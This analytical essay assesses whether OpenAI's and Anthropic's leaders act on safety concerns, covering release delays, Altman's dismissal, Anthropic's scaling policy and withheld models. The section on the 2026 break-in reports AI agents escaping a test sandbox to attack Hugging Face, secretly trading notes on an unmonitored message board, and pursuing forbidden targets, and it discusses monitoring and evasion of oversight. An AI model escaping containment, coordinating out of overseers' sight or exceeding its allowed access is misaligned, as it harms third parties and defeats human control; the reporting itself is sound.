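OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company said it had spent more than six months making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts who looked for ways it could do harm. No law required this and no accident had prompted it, so the delay is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders cared about safety before anyone forced them to. But the same months also made GPT-4 more accurate and better at following instructions, which customers wanted.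 The wait was also shorter than it looked, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since early February.

OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, on 30 November 2022, using an older model. In its announcement, it said it wanted to learn from users' feedback. The New York Times reported two months later that executives had also worried about a rival releasing a chatbot first, and had given staff about two weeks to get one ready. According to The Atlantic, that rival was Anthropic.

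Fear of a rival explains the rush better than the desire for feedback, which would have been just as useful in January. In the executives' defence, they probably didn't think they were starting a race, because they expected a modest research preview and not a product with 100 million users. Their messages from that November would show which reason they put first, but those messages do not seem to have become public.

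Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the release might affect competition between AI developers. It published their predictions in the system card, its report on the model's risks and tests. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would do less to speed up competition. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 anyway, with a great deal of publicity.

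Outsiders rarely see the more cautious option that a company turned down. OpenAI was worried enough to commission the forecast, but Google had by then announced its own chatbot, and waiting another six months would have been very expensive. Concern about safety probably explains part of the wait, but competition is the likelier reason that it ended when it did.

### A fifth of the computing power

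In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If, hypothetically, OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 1,000 units two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the later total.

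But the team apparently never got close to its share. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month. Fortune (2024) reported him as saying that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about "the company's core priorities". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

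After Senator Schatz's office sent OpenAI questions about its safety practices that summer, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". He presented this as the promise from the year before, but it was looser, because company-wide safety work can include things OpenAI needs in order to sell its products, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving offensive answers.

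ChatGPT's popularity had left OpenAI short of chips, so research that brought in no revenue had to compete for them with products that earned a lot. That is probably why OpenAI didn't keep the promise, and Altman may still have meant it in July 2023. The announcement was also a job advertisement for machine learning researchers, who would want to hear that they'd have plenty of computing power.

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its superalignment team would be one of the easiest to check, because AI companies keep records of how they use their chips. If every research team got much less than it expected, the likely explanation would be a general shortage, but if only the superalignment team did, that would suggest the leaders had ranked its work last. OpenAI does not seem to have published the figures.

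In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the members to other parts of the company, according to Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. Researchers can continue the same work on other teams, but they may find it harder to secure chips for it when nobody senior works only on safety.

### Altman's dismissal and return

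On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it hard for them to do their job. They gave no examples and didn't mention safety. Some people guessed that the directors had panicked about a dangerous new model, but Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive they appointed, wrote within days that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

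More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days of being fired. His conditions for returning included replacing the board, as Musk's lawyer pointed out at the 2026 trial (exchange published by California Insider).

The employees' threat is poor evidence that they thought safety unimportant. Many owned shares that would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, but he signed too, and testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

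Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors, explained the board's reasons more fully on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. He had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a CSET paper on costly signals that compared the release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint.

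The Musk trial added sworn testimony. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, was concerned that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

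Murati also testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to a New Yorker report cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

An early deployment of GPT-4 in India also alarmed the directors. Microsoft had tried the model on some Bing users there before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment among the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified to growing doubts that the directors could really oversee the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (Piedmont Exedra).

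The directors dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him, and this mattered to them largely because their job was to keep the technology safe. A board can do little about a dangerous model if the chief executive misinforms it about whether anyone has reviewed the model. But the directors don't seem to have thought that any particular model was too dangerous to release. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI after Altman's return, concluded in March 2024 that the cause of the dismissal was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't see what the firm concluded about the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

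The witnesses against Altman were also not fully independent of one another. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that much of the evidence in his memo had come from Murati, and that he hadn't checked it with the other people involved. Murati now runs a competing AI company. When asked at the trial whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings".

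Messages between Altman and the legal department about GPT-4 Turbo would help settle this. If the lawyers told him the model needed a review and he told Murati it didn't, he was trying to get around a safety check, most likely to save time. If he misunderstood them, he was careless about a procedure he was telling the public to rely on.

### The week of testing before GPT-4o

In 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that it was "vital" for AI companies to test their models, internally and externally, before releasing them. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, later quoted this in a letter to him about OpenAI's conduct.

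OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testing period lasted nine days and that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

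Competition is the best explanation for the release of GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the date before it had the test results, so after a bad result it would have had to call off or delay a launch that everyone was already preparing for. But the company did run the tests, and the model passed. GPT-4o was also more a faster version of GPT-4 that could talk than a major advance in ability, so testing it for less than six months was reasonable.

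A week still seems very short. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's own limit for persuasiveness. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times in 2025 that some of its dangerous abilities had turned up only two months into testing.

OpenAI has sometimes postponed a release and cited safety. In June 2024 it delayed GPT-4o's voice feature by a month, partly to make it better at refusing harmful requests and partly to prepare its computers for millions of users. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model with freely downloadable weights, saying that it needed more safety tests and that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released. A strong Chinese model of the same kind came out that day, so some observers suspected that Altman wanted time to improve OpenAI's model.

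### The Hugging Face break-in and the training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in what it thought was a sealed environment. They escaped, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them with the test. The order of events matters for judging OpenAI's motives:

- On 20 July OpenAI discovered the attack and moved to stop it.
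- In late July it began a two-week pause in some of its training.
- On 7 August it said that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.
- On 18 August it described the two-week pause and the new security measures in detail.
- On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer.
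- In early September it began releasing Astra.
- On 20 September another agent under test got onto the internet. OpenAI paused training again and announced on 23 October that it had resumed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the break-in and Astra's abilities. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That may be true of some of the safeguards, but it is hard to believe of the pause. The two-week pause was already well under way when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, after a few days of evaluations. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks after the briefing, OpenAI said it had paused after the break-in to make its training systems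 more secure.

Pressure from Congress probably didn't cause the pause either. A letter from Representative Casar's office, which raised "potential negligence" and called for hearings, was dated 10 August, after the pause had begun. The letter may have influenced how OpenAI described the pause eight days later, when Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

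A pause after an incident is weaker evidence of concern about safety than a pause before one. Even if OpenAI did not care about extinction, it would have stopped its agents from attacking other businesses, because the victims might sue and the same security hole might let the agents damage its own systems. Before the break-in, it would have had few reasons to stop other than concern about safety.

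Before July, OpenAI closely monitored its agents only in the work it considered riskiest. According to Forlini, the agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. It could have had much of that protection earlier. The risk was less obvious then than it looks now, but OpenAI's leaders had been warning for years about AI systems that people couldn't control.

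The restrictions on Astra are better evidence, because OpenAI had committed to them before any incident. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, so it limited its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

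But OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached a threshold. In July, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the break-in might already have reached the Critical category, which required a pause. A model can qualify as Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and the agents had done something at least close to that. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, one level below Critical. It gave the Critical rating only to Astra, less than three weeks after discovering the attack and with the whole industry watching, so even that decision was made under some outside pressure.

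Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it delayed Astra, because the company hadn't announced a release date. On 8 September, about a month after the first restrictions, Fortune (2026) reported that the rollout had begun. An internal schedule from before the break-in would show whether OpenAI gave up months of sales or almost none.

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. In tests modelled on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when OpenAI turned its safeguards off, and Astra never did. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had released a model that it admitted would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring. The question is reasonable because good behaviour in a test is less reassuring from a model that is better at avoiding scrutiny. Competition would explain the release, but OpenAI could also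 have honestly concluded that the safeguards were good enough.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that an agent got out of OpenAI's testing systems on 20 September, despite the security improvements the company had announced in August. The known damage was minor, since the agent had sent queries to a public chatbot, but OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had made its systems more secure. It resumed training about four weeks later, after barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

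The second pause is somewhat better evidence of concern than the first, because a company that only wanted to limit the damage could have fixed one flaw without pausing. But the agent escaped eight days after Altman had publicly backed slower development, so not pausing would have been embarrassing.

How much OpenAI has given up for safety is hard to total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). That is a large sacrifice if it lasts. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks.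 OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). OpenAI didn't say what the information was.

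A week later the researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Each had a different story:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said separately that the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job.
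- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

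OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the policies were clear. The researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation "in real time", which makes an honest mistake plausible and instant dismissal look harsh. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak may have broken a rule while trying to do his job well, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because METR was investigating the company.

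Balesni went further than the letter and wrote that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. Wang said the problem was an email she had opened by mistake, which hardly fits Balesni's description but does fit the word "accessing" in OpenAI's first statement.

Fear of legal trouble explains the dismissals at least as well as hostility to safety work does. Members of Congress had already raised possible negligence in the incident METR was examining, so a frank message to METR's staff could later have helped someone suing OpenAI. Technology companies also routinely punish leaks, and The Information had published an article about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. The researchers deny being the article's source.

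Several records would help to separate these explanations, including the policy's August text, a log of what Korbak and Balesni shared, and any record of how OpenAI treated staff who had shared similar details with a commercial partner. OpenAI's future conduct will also help. Altman had promised on 12 September to bring in embedded evaluators, and the researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out. If METR gets full access, the dispute will look more like one about confidentiality, but the researchers' account will be much easier to believe if OpenAI quietly narrows that access.

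## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, three months before OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework. In the RSP, Anthropic promised, more plainly than OpenAI later did, to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards to handle them. It removed that promise in February 2026, apparently without ever having had to stop.

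### How the original policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

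Each level came with safeguards. Anthropic had to have some of them, mainly security against theft, before it trained such a model. It had to have others, such as filters against misuse, before anybody used the model, including its own staff. The rule worked like this:

- Anthropic would test for the next level's abilities whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and also every three months. (Effective computing power counts better training methods as if they were extra chips.)
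- The tests would give a warning while the model was still about a factor of six below the real danger line, so that it wouldn't cross the line between two tests.
- If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
- If they weren't ready, it would pause. Unless closer study showed a false alarm, it would not resume until they were.

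Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". It wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Why a rule is better evidence than a speech

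A speech about extinction doesn't commit a company to any particular action. Anthropic's policy committed it to pause under a stated condition, so employees and outsiders could check later whether it had kept its word. Anthropic also chose the condition before it knew which model would meet it or how many customers would be waiting. This mattered because a company that decides case by case can usually find a reason why a particular model is safe enough.

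The promise required little of Anthropic in 2023, because the company would have to pause only if a model met the condition. A company that expected to rewrite the rule before then could have made the same promise. To change the policy, Anthropic needed only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of its directors, and get its board's approval. But Anthropic made the promise more embarrassing to break by advertising it. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to proposals from the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

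### What the policy changed

The clearest effect came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also describes more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights.

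The classifiers required "moderate" extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, so Anthropic had to vet customers, such as biologists, who needed exemptions. It does not seem to have published the cost in dollars. Anthropic (2026) later described the costs of ASL-3 as "reasonable".

The best inside account comes from Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and former OpenAI board member who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). The work needed help from busy people across the company, and a publicly declared goal made it harder for them to put it off. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Karnofsky is married to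 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral source, but he was arguing for getting rid of the old policy and had little reason to exaggerate its benefits.

Anthropic also loosened the policy shortly before Opus 4 came out, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complained at the time. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define each level's tests before building models of the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that terrorists were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through a model stolen by one of the few employees able to take it. That is plausible, but the timing is uncomfortable because Anthropic met its standard partly by improving its security and partly by lowering the standard.

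The policy had another visible effect in February 2026, two weeks before Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, much as the policy would have required if the model had reached that threshold.

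### The February 2026 revision

Until then, Anthropic still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, in the previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. This is how it compares with the original:

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
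|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are missing | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in two situations, which depend on competitors |
| Competitors' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's | Anthropic may take them into account, but needs its board and the trust to approve if they weigh heavily |
| Safeguards for future models | A list for each level, written in advance | A recommendation that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety |
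| Finances | Plan them so that a pause is possible | No equivalent |
| Safety targets | Requirements for continuing | A published Roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Test results after release, where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all public models |
| Outside review of the risk assessment | Not required | Required for some extremely capable models |

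Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and said it would maintain or improve them, but it dropped its promise to pause if a future model needed more safeguards than the company could provide.

Anthropic would still delay in two narrow situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could make a strong case for safety, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, it would wait until it had done as well as they had. But if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which seems the most likely case, Anthropic has no obligation to wait. Karnofsky himself thinks the benefits of this part of the policy are "pretty low".

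Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests were ambiguous, since a model could pass all the quick ones without anyone being able to show that it was dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

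Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### The commercial pressure

In the same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Amodei has also spoken of the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values.

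The funding round probably didn't cause the rewrite, because Karnofsky says he began pushing for it a year earlier, in February 2025. The money would also have helped cover salaries and rent during a pause. But investors who value a company at $380 billion expect it to grow enormously, and a rule that could keep it from releasing new models for years would threaten that growth. It would be useful to know what Anthropic told those investors about the RSP and what the board said about the change.

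### Whether conditions changed

Anthropic's explanation is largely that it made the promise sincerely but events didn't go as it expected. It had hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would step in by the time the hardest safeguards were required. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish such plans, but nobody required them to pause.

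However, little of this was new in February 2026. Karnofsky says that his view of the politics was "not a very recent update" and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. Anthropic had fierce competitors in 2023 too, and it wrote then that their recklessness would be no excuse.

The promise had become more likely to take effect soon. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the expected safeguards ready by then except by pausing, "potentially for years", or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same.

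### Whether the promise was only good while it was affordable

Anthropic's conduct fits this suspicion fairly well. It kept the rule while doing so required only a moderate sacrifice, and dropped it when the sacrifice threatened to become huge. It had also adjusted smaller rules that proved inconvenient. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, reported the lapse, and extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse.

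Karnofsky, who helped the nonprofit METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of their core goals. He doesn't believe that any frontier company will unilaterally slow down significantly because of such a policy. He calls the old commitments "implied", but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression they gave. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy simply as a commitment to pause. Karnofsky didn't work at Anthropic in 2023, so his view is poor evidence of what Amodei intended then.

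A purely cynical company would probably have written the policy without the footnote about competitors and the clause about finances, which now make the reversal look worse. In 2026 it could have kept the promise but defined the higher levels so weakly that they never forced a pause. Anthropic says it considered easy definitions and rejected them as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Changing the rule openly exposed Anthropic to criticism, and a November 2026 statement calling the company unsafe cited the change.

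Anthropic's leaders most likely meant the promise but had not faced what keeping it could require. Nobody had to decide in 2023 whether to give up the company's place at the frontier for several years. When that decision came closer, they weren't willing to bind themselves to doing so. This suggests that Anthropic cares enough about safety to accept moderate sacrifices, but it leaves open whether the company would sacrifice its place among the leading AI developers.

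### Whether pausing alone reduces risk

Anthropic defends removing the promise with the same reasoning it gives for its race to the top. It argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it could no longer study the most advanced models or influence how others build them.

The argument depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's next models would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models would add 4. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 5 points to 4. If its rivals win its customers, hire its researchers and drop safeguards they had copied from it, their share might rise to 6, which is more than the original total. If they slow down because they have one fewer competitor, their share might fall to 3.

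There is some evidence on each side. Other companies have copied Anthropic's policy and its classifiers, so it has influence it could lose. But they copied the policy while it still contained the promise to pause. Competition from Anthropic has also sped up other companies, and reportedly led OpenAI to rush the release of ChatGPT. But several companies are now at the frontier, and the others would still race one another if Anthropic stopped.

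A pause could also raise the alarm, because the sacrifice would make the warning more credible. Karnofsky, however, thinks that a pause in early 2026 would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its competitors raise money and recruit. He adds that a proposal to end a race in a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance.

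His argument is stronger against a pause of years than against one of weeks. OpenAI paused training twice later in 2026, for only weeks each time, and remained one of the leading companies. Anthropic could have replaced its open-ended promise with a short compulsory delay, long enough for outsiders to examine the evidence.

Someone who was terrified of AI could reasonably accept Anthropic's argument, so dropping the promise is consistent with real concern. But an executive who only wanted to stay ahead would find the argument just as attractive. Any frontier company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Karnofsky thinks some companies would welcome a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He denies that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would prefer a joint pause but each fears being the only one to stop. If he is right, only governments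 could bring about a general slowdown, and Anthropic's efforts to get them to act would be a better test of its motives than its willingness to stop alone.

### Transparency and outside review instead

Amodei has since defended the new approach by arguing that transparency and outside review do more good than the old promise. Karnofsky gives the best evidence for this. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a major threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models hadn't crossed one. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he expects people to write more honest reports when their conclusions can't shut down the company.

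The same evidence also supports keeping the promise and letting someone outside Anthropic judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under the 2026 policy, outside reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic and may publish their criticism, but they cannot overrule Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision. Anthropic must arrange a full review only when a report both covers a model capable of roughly doubling the pace of AI progress and omits important information. The company said it was already running trial reviews before it was required to.

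Some later changes strengthened oversight and others weakened it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promised completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular security clearance. It also made a compulsory review less likely by specifying that a model would not cross the research threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work but other factors kept overall progress steady.

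Outsiders can follow the Roadmap's results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal almost three months early by building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the outside hackers Anthropic pays to look for them. But Anthropic sets and grades its own goals, and if it misses one, it has to explain why but can keep training.

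In the July version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even when the policy doesn't require it. It has shown some willingness to wait without the old promise. It withheld its Mythos model from general release in the spring, and Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that it delayed another model in November. That same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since February, Anthropic's own policy has relied mostly on the company's willingness to do this.

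## Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has more than once withheld a working model from the public when no law required it to. These delays are the most direct test of whether concern about safety changes what a company does, because releasing the model would bring in money. But a delay is good evidence of concern only if the company could have released the model, expected to lose something by waiting, and had no other strong reason to wait.

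### The Claude of 2022

Anthropic first publicly described holding back a model in two sentences of *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, the month Claude went on sale. It said it had built a first version of Claude about a year earlier and chosen to use it to study safety instead of releasing it. Anthropic was now offering Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It added that it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field.

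*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, reports that Amodei held the chatbot back in the summer of 2022 to do more safety testing and to avoid triggering a race. Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". On a podcast in February 2026, he called the choice "very commercially expensive" and said that "probably the world gained a few months" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026).

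These accounts give nearly the same reason for holding back, but the later ones emphasize more what Anthropic gave up. All of them date from after ChatGPT's success, when the story made Anthropic look responsible and technically ahead. No memo or release plan from 2022 seems to be public.

Anthropic certainly had a chatbot by April 2022, when its researchers published a paper on training one to be helpful and harmless. They released some of the training data but not the model. OpenAI's executives seem to have worried about Anthropic's chatbot, since they reportedly rushed ChatGPT out to release it before Anthropic released its own. If so, holding Claude back didn't prevent the race, because OpenAI's guess about Claude helped start it.

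The loss of billions is clear only in hindsight. Before ChatGPT, not even OpenAI expected a chatbot to become hugely popular, and Anthropic, with about 50 employees, would have struggled to serve many users. Amodei's motives depend on how much he expected to lose, which was surely less than Anthropic did lose. Waiting was also fairly normal at the time, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for months before releasing it.

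The release of Claude in March 2023 is also weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. A company that had waited only to avoid starting a race had no reason to keep waiting once OpenAI had started one with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had also shown that people wanted chatbots, so a company without that worry would have launched around then too. Anthropic also needed money. FTX, a cryptocurrency firm that had invested $500 million in it, had collapsed the previous November.

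In the months before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had a product it could probably have sold in some form, but didn't sell it. This is decent evidence that Amodei wanted to avoid a race, and it fits the fear of an "arms race" he had expressed in 2017, but it shows little about how much he would give up to avoid one.

### What Mythos could do and who could use it

By 2026 Anthropic was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and had customers waiting for its next model. In March, Anthropic accidentally leaked data about a more powerful model, and Fortune revealed that it existed. On 7 April the company announced it as Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

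Its reason was that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Three examples had already been repaired:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
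- In FFmpeg, which a great many programs use to handle video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written it by April. Outsiders could therefore check much of the claim about what Mythos could do, which is unusual for a warning about AI.

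Eleven outside organisations received access as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software could use the model to search that software for flaws. This was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

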